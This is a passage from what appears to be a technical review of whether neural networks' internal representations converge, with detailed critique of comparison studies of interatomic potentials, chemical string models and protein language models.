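Comparing untrained networks can't detect agreement that comes from the training procedure. One way to test for such agreement is to train the same architectures on artificial data that has the same simple statistics as the real data but no underlying system. If these networks agree as closely as those trained on the real data, simple statistics and a common training procedure are enough to explain the agreement.

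*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) creates such data by generating images that match the low-order statistics of real ones, such as averages and correlations between pairs of pixels, but are otherwise as random as possible. Networks did well on these images early in training and lost the ability later. Agreement between weak networks may therefore reflect little more than averages and correlations, so the control should include networks at several levels of performance.

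For measurements over time, researchers can use phase scrambling, which *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) describes for brain responses to sound. Phase scrambling splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, keeps the strength of each wave and randomises its timing. This removes sharp events, such as the start of a word.

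Whether a scrambled control works depends on the system. The position of a gently swinging pendulum traces a single wave, so scrambling its phase only changes where the swing begins, and the result still describes a pendulum. Scrambling the phases of position and speed separately would break the relation between them. For sequences generated by a grammar, a suitable control preserves how often each symbol follows another but removes the hierarchy of rules.

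### Choosing inputs and variables in advance

The comparison should include at least two sets of fresh inputs, because agreement on one set may not carry over to another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that how well agreement carries over depends most on the models' training objectives. When Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis with pictures of objects in cluttered rooms, the ranking of models largely held (correlation of 0.81). Researchers using a simulator can draw the inputs at random instead of choosing them by hand.

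Experimenters should state beforehand which variables they expect the networks to share. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, makes this easy by separating the world, the process that generates data from it, and the model. Park's world is the coordinates of 5,075 cities, and the data are answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities. The networks receive only arbitrary city numbers and answers, so a linear probe can test whether they have reconstructed the coordinates. Networks with no kinds of question in common had more similar representations when each had learned two or three kinds instead of one. Park tested only one architecture and notes that a full test would need several.

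For natural systems, the list should contain governing variables that neither network learned to output, such as the temperature of a gas when the networks predict only how its molecules move. It should also contain decoys that reflect researchers' habits, such as the time step of a simulation or the exposure time of an image. If the agreement comes from the world, networks with different data and architectures should share the governing variables more reliably than the decoys. Researchers have to write the list before they search, because a long search will find some matches by accident. If they test 50 irrelevant variables and each has a 5% chance of appearing shared by accident, they can expect two or three false discoveries.

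Finding a variable in both networks doesn't show that it produced their agreement. Researchers can check this by comparing neighbours only among inputs with nearly the same value of the variable. If two networks agree about gases in general but not about gases at 300 kelvins, temperature probably accounts for most of the agreement. Researchers can also subtract the variable's contribution from the embeddings and measure the overlap again. Duraphe and colleagues did this with galaxies' brightness, colour and redshift, and most of the overlap remained, so those three quantities can't be its main source.

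### What the patterns would mean

The next table gives invented neighbour overlaps for four clear outcomes of the crossed design.

| Explanation favoured | Same data, different architecture | Same architecture, different data | Both different | Both different, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Shared data | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Shared architecture | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
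| Similarity of the inputs | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The pairs of networks that share neither data nor architecture matter most. A score of 0.45 would be strong evidence for the world-driven view if it rose with performance, fell sharply for networks trained on the artificial data, and depended on the variables named in advance. If networks trained on the artificial data also scored 0.45, the high score would provide little evidence about the underlying system.

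Real results are likely to be mixed. Suppose the four scores were 0.50, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.05, and networks trained on the artificial data scored 0.12 when both data and architecture differed. Shared data and shared architecture would both matter, but the 0.13 gap between 0.25 and 0.12 would remain. The world could explain that gap, and so could any human choice common to both datasets, such as a preference for bright galaxies.

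To test the Aristotelian view too, researchers would check whether calibrated CKA and neighbour overlap both rise with performance, or only neighbour overlap does, in the model pairs that share neither data nor architecture.

If overlap in those pairs is low, the next step is to probe both networks for the variables named in advance. The evidence against the world-driven view would be strongest if the networks lacked those variables but still performed well on tasks that require them.

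## Molecules and materials

Research groups have released dozens of models of molecules and materials that differ in design and training data, so researchers can test for convergence by comparing existing models. In December 2025, three groups posted the first versions of studies that examined overlapping kinds of model and reached different conclusions. Sathya Edamadaka, Soojung Yang and colleagues concluded that the models' representations become more alike as the models improve (*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*). Li and Walsh (2025) concluded that seven models share one geometry (*Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*). Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2026) found that four models each encode chemistry in a distinct way (*Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*).

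### What an interatomic potential learns from

The energy of a group of atoms depends on which elements they are and where each atom sits. Calculating this energy from quantum mechanics is slow, so researchers do it once for many structures and train an interatomic potential on the results. The potential then predicts the total energy E of a new structure from each atom's element and position. The force on atom i then follows from how E changes with the atom's position r:

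$$F_i=-\frac{\partial E}{\partial r_i}$$

Conservative potentials calculate forces this way. Others predict forces directly, which saves computing time but can produce forces that don't correspond to any energy.

The network gives each atom an embedding, which its layers update using information from nearby atoms. The final embedding describes both the atom and its surroundings, so a carbon atom in diamond and one in graphite get different embeddings. Many of these networks are equivariant, which means rotating a structure rotates the predicted forces with it.

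Nobody can calculate the energy of a large structure exactly, so the training data depend on an approximation, usually density functional theory. Its versions differ mainly in their functional, a formula that approximates the part of the electrons' interaction with no known exact expression. The resulting errors are systematic. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (Stepurko and Laulainen, 2026) notes that calculations with a popular functional called PBE underestimate measured band gaps by roughly 30% to 50%. A band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. Two potentials that learn from PBE calculations may agree partly because they learned the same errors.

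Chorna and colleagues compared two models with the same design, MACE, trained on datasets that differ only in the functional. Their embeddings differed about as much as those of MACE models trained on quite different collections of materials. Some of the difference may come from the random starting points of training, but the result suggests that people's choice of this approximation affects what a potential learns.

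### Models that read strings and models that read coordinates

Edamadaka and colleagues compared 59 models, including interatomic potentials, models that read molecules as strings of characters, general language models, and protein models, which agreed even more closely across different kinds of input. They sampled 50,000 structures from each of several datasets and took every model's last hidden layer, averaged over the atoms so that each structure had one embedding. Their main score, CKNNA, is a version of CKA that counts only close neighbours:

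$$\text{CKNNA}=\frac{S(A,B)}{\sqrt{S(A,A)\,S(B,B)}},\qquad S(A,B)=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,(\bar K_A)_{ij}(\bar K_B)_{ij}$$

The two K tables are the centred tables of inner products from CKA. α is 1 if input j is among the 25 nearest neighbours of input i in both models, and 0 otherwise. Among 50,000 structures, unrelated models would share about 0.05% of their neighbours, so chance adds almost nothing to the score.

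The string models mostly used SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule as one line of text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO, which lists two carbons and an oxygen and leaves out the hydrogens. On QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small organic molecules, a string model and a potential resembled each other less than two models with the same kind of input did. Even so, the similarity scores between the string models and the Orb family of potentials were higher than those of any pair of vision and language models in Huh and colleagues' study. The chemical study used a larger sample, which usually lowers such scores, so the comparison probably understates the agreement between the chemical models.

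Edamadaka and colleagues attribute the agreement to the data. The molecules in QM9 are close to their lowest-energy shapes, which their atoms and bonds largely determine. A molecule's string and its coordinates therefore contain nearly the same information, which is rarely true of a photograph and its caption.

More surprisingly, the general language models DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS strongly resembled the chemical string models when given SMILES strings, and they resembled the potentials about as much as the chemical string models did. They may have picked up chemical knowledge from the large amount of human writing they trained on, some of which is about chemistry. But the notation alone could also produce the similarity. A SMILES string spells out a molecule's atoms, rings and branches, so a network that only tracked which characters occur would already place molecules of similar composition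 close together. A potential would do the same, because its input includes the elements.

Qwen3's representations were close to noise when it was given a list of atomic coordinates instead of a string. The similarity therefore seems to depend on the notation, although Qwen3 may just be bad at reading long lists of numbers. Running untrained language models on the same strings would show how much similarity the notation produces by itself.

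### Does similarity grow with accuracy?

To test for convergence, Edamadaka and colleagues measured how accurately each potential predicted the energies of 1,000 materials from OMat24, a collection of more than 118 million inorganic structures. The lower a potential's error, the more it resembled UMA Medium, the best model in the comparison.

A shared training set could explain much of this trend. The test materials came from OMat24, which was also part of UMA Medium's training data and was used to train many other potentials. Potentials trained on OMat24 are likely to be both more accurate on the test and more similar to UMA Medium than those trained only on the older MPtrj collection. The trend within a single family is better evidence. Among versions of EquiformerV2 trained on the same materials, the larger and more accurate ones were more similar to UMA Medium. But these versions were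 also trained on OMat24, so the larger ones may only have learned the same dataset better.

On QM9, potentials with lower errors also had representations more like that of the most accurate one. This result comes from a global measure on 1,000 molecules, without calibration, so chance may have contributed more to it. MACE-OFF was an exception, because it was accurate but its representation did not resemble those of the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that MACE-OFF has learned a solution that works for small molecules but generalises poorly, and they note that an Orb model clearly beats it on a broader benchmark. MACE-OFF is also the only potential in the comparison trained purely on organic molecules. The shared-source view predicts that a model trained on unusual data can be accurate and still have an unusual representation.

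The number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary was more consistent across models, at about 5 for QM9, 8 for a set of stable materials, and 10 for OMat24. This is a weak form of agreement, because two models' embeddings can vary in the same number of directions even if those directions represent different things.

An early workshop abstract for *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, which covered 49 models, was more cautious. It described the similarity across kinds of input as "modest" for molecules and materials, and reported "some hint" of convergence.

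### Familiar and unfamiliar structures

Models can also be very similar on data where they perform badly. Edamadaka and colleagues compared the familiar materials of OMat24 with OMol25, whose molecules are often larger and more complex than anything most of the potentials had trained on. They used information imbalance to measure how much of the information in one model is also in another.

On familiar materials, models grouped by training set, and accurate potentials were alike while weak ones differed from one another. On OMol25, models grouped by architecture, and most predicted energies poorly yet held nearly identical information. Edamadaka and colleagues infer that the models all lack the same features needed to describe these molecules properly. However, the models shared fewer close neighbours on OMol25 than on OMat24, so only the global agreement increased.

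The shared-design view predicts this pattern for inputs where training helps little. The pattern also resembles Usama and Chang's finding that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones. High global similarity on unfamiliar molecules is therefore poor evidence that models have found structure in the world.

The result for familiar materials also fits poorly with the world-driven view, which implies that the best networks should resemble one another whatever data they trained on. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that today's models are still limited by their training data and do not yet encode a universal structure of matter. This conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

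### A common space built from anchor atoms

Li and Walsh compared single atoms instead of whole structures. They passed 27,136 crystals through seven potentials, which gave 282,847 atomic embeddings per model. The embeddings had different lengths, 128 entries in the MACE models and 256 in the Orb models, and no common orientation. Li and Walsh therefore chose a set of anchors, the same atoms in the same crystals for every model, and described each atom by its similarity to them:

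$$z_i=\left[\cos(e_i,a_1),\,\cos(e_i,a_2),\,\ldots,\,\cos(e_i,a_K)\right]$$

Here e is the atom's embedding in one model, the a's are the same model's embeddings of the K anchors, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If one model's space is a rotated and enlarged copy of another's, each atom's embedding makes the same angles with the anchors' embeddings in both, so the two models produce identical lists. The arrangement became stable at about 100 anchors.

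This method constructs shared coordinates that the models did not already have, and it needs matched atoms to do so. Li and Walsh selected the anchors by clustering the embeddings of MACE-small, one of the seven models, so the common space may suit the MACE family best.

In the common space, all seven models grouped the elements much as the periodic table does. For instance, the halogens fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine lay together along a smooth path. This is good evidence for a world-driven abstraction, because the models were trained to predict energies and forces, not to sort elements into groups, and a MACE network with random weights showed no chemical grouping. The choice of functional is also unlikely to have caused the grouping, since elements in the same column of the periodic table have similar arrangements of outer electrons and therefore behave alike. However, the random-weight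 control covers only one design and relies on plots of the embeddings.

The similarity scores are harder to interpret. On the Procrustes measure, which rotates one set of embeddings onto another, the MACE-MP-0 variants scored above 0.86. Neighbour overlap was below 0.38 for every pair of models and close to zero between the Orb models and the equivariant ones. Li and Walsh conclude that the models share a global arrangement but differ in local neighbourhoods, which is the reverse of what the Aristotelian hypothesis predicts.

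The figure of 0.38 understates the local agreement. Li and Walsh divide the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct atoms on the two lists combined, so two lists of ten atoms that share five score 5/15, or 0.33. The usual measure divides by the length of one list, which would give 0.5. By that measure, 0.38 corresponds to an overlap of up to 55%. The projection onto anchors, which isn't needed to measure neighbour overlap, lowers the score further, since the models shared more neighbours in their original embeddings.

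The seven models are also not fully independent. Three are the small, medium and large versions of MACE-MP-0, which share an architecture and a training set, MPtrj. The other four were all trained on OMat24. Only 9 of the 21 possible pairs differ in both training set and design family.

Li and Walsh also measured how far one model's cloud of points would have to move to match another's. By this measure, the Orb models were furthest from all the others, including the two trained on the same dataset as Orb. Model design therefore seems to have mattered more than training data here, contrary to what Edamadaka and colleagues found for familiar materials.

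Agreement between models was weaker on how atoms are arranged than on which elements a material contains. The models' embeddings of one sodium-based oxide had cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.87 with MACE-large's, apart from one Orb model at 0.54. Li and Walsh also compared two polymorphs of titanium dioxide, which are crystals with the same elements in the same proportions but different structures. For each model, they subtracted one polymorph's embedding from the other's. They write that these differences had a similarity of at most 0.40 with MACE-large's, but their table lists 0.46 for MACE-medium and 0.47 for MACE-omat. The six values in the table range from 0.14 to 0.47, all below those for the oxide, although one pair of crystals is limited evidence.

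They also tested whether embeddings from different models are interchangeable. For the reaction that forms barium titanate, they subtracted the reactants' embeddings from the product's. The resulting vectors from the conservative Orb model and MACE-large had a similarity of 0.48. When they subtracted MACE-large's reactant embeddings from Orb's product embedding instead, the similarity to MACE-large's vector rose to 0.82, which they took as a sign of compatibility. But these two vectors share the same reactant embeddings, which can raise the similarity even if the two models' product embeddings have little in common.

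### Predicting one model's embeddings from another's

Chorna and colleagues measured how well one potential's embeddings predict another's. They took four potentials with different designs and training sets, and passed 9,461 varied structures through all of them. For each ordered pair of models, they fitted the linear map P that best turns the first model's embedding x of an atom into the second model's embedding x′. They then measured the error on 1,000 atoms that they had held back:

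$$\text{global error}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x'_i-Px_i\rVert^2}$$

This is the global feature reconstruction error. An error of 0 means perfect prediction. Because they had scaled each model's embeddings to a total variance of 1, an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average embedding. The local version fits a separate map around each test atom, using only the atoms nearest to it in the first model's embeddings, so it can follow a curved relationship that a single linear map would miss.

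| Comparison | Global error | Local error |
|---|---|---|
| Four different potentials, last layer | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| The same four, at an earlier layer | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| MACE trained on four different datasets | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| From a PET model of energy to one of electronic states | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| From the PET model of electronic states to the one of energy | 0.56 | 0.28 |

The four potentials have more in common than the raw errors between them suggest, though Chorna and colleagues emphasise how large those errors are. Each error is the square root of the share of variation that the map fails to predict. A global error of 0.66 therefore means that one linear map misses about 44% of the variation in another model's embeddings and accounts for roughly 56%. The local maps account for about 86%. Some of this agreement must come from the identity of the elements, which every model receives as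 input.

Comparing models of the same design trained on different datasets gave much smaller errors than comparing different potentials, which suggests that design matters. The prediction task matters too. The two PET models have nearly the same design and were trained on the same structures, but one predicts energies and forces while the other predicts how many states are available to electrons at each energy. They differed almost as much as unrelated potentials.

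Two potentials retrained from the same parent are also not independent evidence of convergence, because their representations remain similar. Chorna and colleagues retrained a PET model on a battery material in four ways, and each version's embeddings could still be used to predict those of the others and of the original with little error. A model trained from scratch on the same material differed more from all of them.

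Chorna and colleagues were not surprised by the differences between potentials, because training constrains the embeddings only weakly. A model could in principle store the energy in one entry of its embedding and use the rest for unrelated features of the structure. Two models could therefore share an important variable even if the reconstruction error is high.

### Why the three studies disagree

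Shi and colleagues show that a stricter measure and a looser one can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models. The three chemical studies also differ in what they compared.

| | Edamadaka and colleagues | Li and Walsh | Chorna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whole structures, averaged over atoms | Mostly single atoms | Mostly single atoms |
| Inputs | Molecules and materials | Crystals | Varied molecules and materials |
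| Layer | Last hidden layer | One embedding per atom, projected onto anchors | Mostly the last layer |
| Main question | Are close neighbours the same? | Do the layouts match after rotation? | Can a fitted map predict one model from another? |
| Baseline | Random embeddings | Untrained MACE network | Variants of one design |

The measures conflict most clearly over the MACE-MP-0 models. Li and Walsh found that the small, medium and large versions shared relatively few neighbours, but Chorna and colleagues used a linear map to reconstruct each version's embeddings almost perfectly from those of the others. The three versions therefore seem to hold the same information in spaces that are unevenly stretched relative to one another.

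MACE-OFF is a similar case. It shared few neighbours with most materials models in Edamadaka and colleagues' comparison, including MACE models trained on materials. Yet Chorna and colleagues could predict its embeddings of organic structures from those of a MACE model trained on materials, with a global error of 0.02, compared with 0.36 in the other direction. MACE-OFF's embeddings appear to contain part of the information in the materials model's embeddings, which a symmetric score can't show.

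Averaging over atoms probably explains another conflict between results. Edamadaka and colleagues found the conservative Orb models strongly similar to MACE on small molecules, while Li and Walsh found almost no shared neighbours when comparing single atoms. An average keeps a structure's composition but discards the variation among its atoms. When Chorna and colleagues plotted averaged embeddings, the four potentials showed loosely similar patterns. When they added statistics on how the atoms vary around the average, the common pattern largely disappeared and the errors rose to 0.87 (global) and 0.83 (local).

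None of the three studies calibrated its scores against shuffled pairings. This matters less than for pictures and captions, because the main chemical comparisons used tens or hundreds of thousands of inputs, and Chorna and colleagues tested their maps on new atoms. A bigger problem is that the models receive similar inputs, since every potential is given the elements as part of its input, and shuffling does not correct for this similarity.

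### A property that neither model learned to output

Stepurko and Laulainen took a more direct approach and looked for the same nine physical properties in two potentials, Orb-v3 and UMA-S, on 154,875 crystals. The band gap is the most informative of the nine because it depends on the electrons, while the potentials receive only atoms and are trained to predict energies, forces and stresses.

A flexible predictor fitted on the embeddings accounted for 89% of the variation in band gap for Orb and 91% for UMA. It reached 70% when given only a description of the composition, and it did 27 to 30 percentage points worse with embeddings from untrained versions of the two networks than with those from the trained ones. Learning to predict energies and forces therefore led both networks to represent something closely related to the band gap. Density and stiffness are less informative tests, because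 the untrained networks did nearly as well on them.

After removing the effect of element identity, Stepurko and Laulainen found a neighbour overlap of only 0.248 between the two models. Yet a linear predictor fitted on one model's embeddings worked on the other's after they fitted a linear map between the two sets. The scores for all nine properties stayed within 0.05 of the original in one direction, and eight of the nine stayed within 0.06 in the other. The models hold much the same information about these properties but in different coordinates, which is why the map is needed.

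Both potentials trained on OMat24, so the test does not compare models trained on separate data. However, OMat24 alone is unlikely to explain the result, because a version of Orb trained on other collections scored within 0.012 of the original on every property, in a smaller sample. People still chose the approximations used to compute all these collections and the band gaps that Stepurko and Laulainen used to fit their predictors. A probe also cannot show that either potential uses the band gap to predict energies.

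### Chemical language models and the choice of notation

A further problem for models that read SMILES strings is that one molecule has many valid strings. Ethanol can be written as CCO or OCC, depending on which end the string starts from. *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) explains that software can canonicalise the strings by following a fixed order through each molecule, so that every molecule gets exactly one string. That order is a human convention, and a model can come to depend on it.

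In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) found such a dependence in MoLFormer, which had trained on canonical strings. They broke its embeddings down into simpler features. Rewriting a molecule as a different valid string disturbed these features more than corrupting the string so that it no longer described a valid molecule. Many of the most affected features in the early layers tracked character positions in the string, but later layers also contained features for chemical structure, such as nitrogen atoms within particular groups. In 16 of 21 tests of drug-related properties, simple predictors worked better on these features than on either MoLFormer's embeddings or standard chemical descriptors.

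Sieben and Zimmermann are more sceptical in *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* (2026). They trained a series of string models and tested them on 64 datasets. The trained models were no better than an untrained one at telling molecules from slightly edited versions. An untrained network's output is roughly a random mixture of character counts, which is enough to detect most edits. The models also gave very different embeddings to different strings for the same molecule, even when training had included alternative strings.

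Sieben and Zimmermann also replaced the molecules in the training data with English Wikipedia articles. On some tasks, this preserved much of the benefit of training on molecules, so part of that benefit does not come from learning chemistry. On others, including a test of toxicity, some of the improvement appeared only with real SMILES strings. Training also made chemical properties easier to predict from the embeddings. For 217 calculated properties, a linear probe's median R² (the share of variation it accounts for) was 0.34 in the untrained model, 0.59 in a model trained to fill in missing characters, and 0.82 in a model trained on the properties themselves.

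These findings weaken the evidence from Edamadaka and colleagues' string models, which received canonical strings. The potentials received no strings, so the canonical convention alone can't explain why the string models resemble them, but character counts might. Researchers could test this by rewriting each molecule as a randomly chosen valid string and repeating the comparison with trained and untrained string models. The potentials' input coordinates would stay the same, so agreement that reflects the molecules themselves should persist and be clearly higher for the trained models.

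## Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. Biologists write it as a string with one letter per amino acid. Unlike a SMILES string, this string has only one possible order, because the letters follow the chain from one end to the other. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Models trained on the strings have representations similar to each other's and to those of models trained on the shapes. But many proteins evolved from common ancestors, so the representations may be similar because they capture ancestry, not how proteins fold.

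### Learning from hidden amino acids

A protein language model learns by filling in blanks. Training hides some of the letters in a sequence, often 15%, and adjusts the network to give the missing ones higher probability. The usual score is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}-\log p(x_i\mid\text{visible letters})\right)$$

M is the set of hidden positions, and p is the probability the model gives the correct amino acid x_i. A model that always gives the correct amino acid a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1, and one that gives all 20 amino acids equal probability has a perplexity of 20.

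A network can learn about protein folding by predicting missing amino acids. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 touches a negatively charged one at position 80 in the folded protein. A mutation that reverses the first charge may spoil the fold unless another mutation reverses the second charge. Most surviving sequences will therefore have opposite charges at the two positions, so a network can better predict the amino acid at position 80 if it uses the one at position 12.

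Mutation produced the protein variants, not humans, and natural selection removed many that worked badly. However, many models learn from the same collections of sequences. ESM-2, ESM C and ESM-3, three generations of one model family, were all trained on UniRef50, which groups similar sequences so that near-copies count less.

### Sequence models and structure models

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* compares protein models on 50,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of shapes measured in laboratories. The representations of sequence models and structure models were nearly twice as similar as those of the most similar pairs of string and coordinate models for small molecules. Edamadaka and colleagues cite evidence that large sequence models learn constraints on folding without receiving any structures.

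Some of the agreement has simpler explanations. ESM-3 and ProstT5 accept both sequences and structures, and each appears in the comparison twice, so some of the pairs compare a network with itself. The other two structure models, ESM-IF1 and ProteinMPNN, are trained to predict which amino acids would fold into a given shape. Their last layers therefore support the same kind of output as those of the sequence models, and averaging over a whole protein may leave mainly information about its mix of amino acids. The small-molecule models did not share a target in this way. The archive also holds many structures of the same protein or its close relatives, which any competent model would represent similarly.

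Yanai, Axel and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive learning unites sequence and structure in a global representation*, found that ESM-3, ProstT5 and a third model, ProTrek, placed sequences and structures in clearly separate regions of two-dimensional maps. This doesn't contradict Edamadaka and colleagues, because two sets of points can lie far apart and still have the same internal arrangement. The neighbour scores are more informative than the maps. ProTrek was trained to place each protein's sequence and structure together, yet its two arrangements agreed on only 31% to 42% of nearest neighbours, depending on the dataset and the number of neighbours. A model that Yanai and colleagues trained only to do this reached 65% to 89%.

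Perfect agreement may not be possible because proteins with unrelated sequences can have similar shapes, and proteins with similar or even identical sequences can have very different shapes.

### Features that ESM-2 and ESM-3 share

Another way to compare two models is to break their embeddings into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites an embedding x as a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from z. In a common version,

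$$z=\text{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad \hat x=Vz+c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W, V, b and c are adjustable numbers. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of z:

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The penalty makes each embedding a combination of a few entries, called features. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied the method to ESM-2 and found up to 2,548 interpretable features per layer. The features corresponded to as many as 143 known biological concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds other molecules.

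Steenwyk (2026), in *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models*, extracted features from ESM-2, which receives only sequences, and ESM-3, which can also receive structures. Of the features, 78% matched between the models, compared with 14.2% when the pairing was random. The matched features also carried most of the information about function, identifying functional sites with a score of 0.925 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.661 for features found in only one model.

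The 15.2% of ESM-3 features that responded most to structural input had closer counterparts in ESM-2 than the features that did not respond to it, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.45 respectively. ESM-2 had never received a structure, so a shared structural input can't explain the match. The match would be expected if ESM-2 had learned something about protein shape from filling in blanks.

However, the two models are far from independent. Meta developed ESM-2, and former members of its team founded EvolutionaryScale, which developed ESM-3. The papers introducing the models share at least five authors. Both models are transformers that learn by filling in blanks, and their training data comes from overlapping databases. ESM-3 was also trained on other kinds of data, including human-written descriptions of protein function, but its sequence training closely resembles that of ESM-2.

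The random baseline doesn't correct for this common ancestry, and a feature that responds to every leucine would have a match in almost any pair of networks. The comparison therefore also needs untrained versions of both models.

Comparisons outside the ESM family suggest that training method affects the features a model learns. *Structural Locality Differentiates Residue-Tokenised Bidirectional and Causal Protein Language Model Families* compares ESM-2, which predicts a missing letter from the letters on both sides, with RITA, which predicts each letter from those before it. At all nine depths tested, ESM-2's features were more local than RITA's, meaning that each tended to respond to amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein. The two models may still share many features.

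### Relatives are not independent examples

Suppose a protein family descends from two ancestors. One had leucine at position 10 and lysine at position 50, and the other had valine and arginine at those positions. If most descendants kept their ancestor's amino acids at both positions, a network can predict lysine at position 50 from leucine at position 10, even if the two positions never touch. Two networks trained on this family will both learn this association without learning any physics from it.

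Biologists have known about this problem for decades. In 1985, the biologist Joseph Felsenstein argued that related species can't count as separate observations because they inherited many of their traits from common ancestors. Arcadia Science (2025), a biology company, describes large biological models as scaled-up versions of the species comparisons he discussed. *Fast and Accurate Multivariate Gaussian Modeling of Protein Families* (2014) notes that shared descent and uneven sequencing both create correlations between positions that are unrelated to function. It partly corrects for this by giving less weight to sequences that have many near-copies in the data. This reduces the influence of crowded branches of the family tree, but the sequences are still related by descent.

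Uneven sampling is also a large part of why models rate proteins from some species as more probable, as Frances Ding and Jacob Steinhardt found in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*. After they controlled for the type of protein, species explained between 26% and 69% of the variation in likelihood, depending on the model, according to a summary by Valence Labs, a drug-discovery research group. They could explain more of the bias when they counted the sequences of each species' relatives as well as its own, with less weight for lineages that split longer ago. The bias therefore reflects how species are related as well as what people chose to sequence.

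Proteins from organisms that live in hot springs are unusually stable, but designers who modify them using a protein language model's likelihoods as a guide may lose the adaptations that make them so. *Protein Language Model Fitness is a Matter of Preference* (Gordon, Lu and Abbeel) traced likelihoods back to the training data and found that related proteins in that data raised a protein's likelihood the most.

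Structure models seem less sensitive to species. *HyperMPNN* reports that when researchers used ProteinMPNN to choose new amino acids for existing protein shapes, the resulting mix was almost the same whether the shapes came from heat-loving organisms or from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. An ESM model closely reproduced the original mix when it redesigned proteins from heat-loving organisms, although a model that receives sequences may simply copy their composition. Species bias is therefore unlikely to explain agreement between ProteinMPNN and a sequence model. Descent could still explain it, because related proteins usually have similar shapes and sequences.

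### Viral proteins and the axis of familiarity

Ding and Steinhardt studied likelihoods, which are outputs. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues connected likelihoods with embeddings in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026). They gave models proteins from six groups of cellular organisms and four groups of viruses, along with shuffled proteins and random strings of amino acids, and looked for the direction in which the embeddings varied most.

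In a version of ESM C with 600 million parameters (adjustable numbers), this one direction accounted for 73.1% of the variation. It ran from cellular proteins through viral proteins to shuffled and random sequences, and its rank correlation with perplexity was 0.961. Bigot and colleagues call it the nativeness axis. Including random sequences extends the axis's range, but perplexity also followed the main direction within each biological group.

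Other models have the same axis. It accounted for 54.3% of the variation in ESM-2 and 67.3% in ESM-3. Perplexity also correlated with the main direction in ProGen2, which predicts amino acids one after another (0.90), and in EvoDiff, a diffusion model (0.95). The axis therefore appears across different training methods, but it measures how well each sequence fits the patterns in the models' training data. Those data contain 119 times as many groups of cellular sequences as groups of viral sequences.

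An axis this dominant can make global similarity scores misleading. Suppose it carried 73.1% of the variation in each of two models, which placed every protein identically along it but had nothing else in common. If the rest of each model's variation lay along a single direction, their CKA would be

$$\frac{0.731^2}{0.731^2+0.269^2}\approx 0.88$$

Spreading the rest over more directions would raise the score further. Two models could therefore look almost identical because the same proteins are easy for both to predict. Edamadaka and colleagues' main score is less vulnerable to this, since it counts only close neighbours and their test set contained no random strings.

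Bigot and colleagues argue that familiarity depends on more than whether a model trained on a particular sequence. They tested ESM C on 1,723 cellular proteins added to a database after the model's release. The median perplexity was 5.3, much closer to the 3.2 for older cellular proteins than to the 15.3 for viral ones. This rules out memorisation of individual sequences as the main cause, but the new proteins probably had many relatives in the training data.

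The effect of model size also suggests that the models rely on knowledge of related proteins. As ESM C grew from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, the share of human viral proteins with a perplexity below 5 rose from about 5% to about 17%. Most of the improvement came in a few families, including the retroviruses, whose proteins often have cellular relatives. Predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly improved. If larger models were mainly learning general rules of folding, the gains would probably be more even across families.

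But the embeddings contain information beyond how familiar a protein is to the model. Linear probes distinguished human viral proteins from cellular ones almost perfectly in the larger models, and did better than perplexity alone. Bigot and colleagues put each cluster of similar sequences entirely in either the training set or the test set so that the probes couldn't rely on close relatives.

### Do the models contain family trees?

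If models agree mainly because of descent, their embeddings should reproduce the family trees that biologists infer from sequences. Tule, Foley and Bodén (2025), in *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?*, tested this on 114 sets of related proteins. For each set, they built a tree with standard software, measured the distance along its branches between each pair of proteins, and correlated these distances with the distances between their embeddings.

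The two generally agreed, most closely for the largest version of ESM-2. The agreement was stronger for distant relationships than for close ones, and fewer than 10% of the neurons were enough to broadly reproduce the tree distances. Scrambling most of each sequence substantially weakened the match, so amino-acid composition alone doesn't explain it.

Agreement with the trees was lower for close relatives. In the families whose sequences aligned with few gaps, the five nearest relatives were the same in ESM-2 and the tree for only 4.6% of proteins, and exactly four of the five matched for another 16.9%. ESM-3, which was also trained on structures, matched the trees less well than ESM-2.

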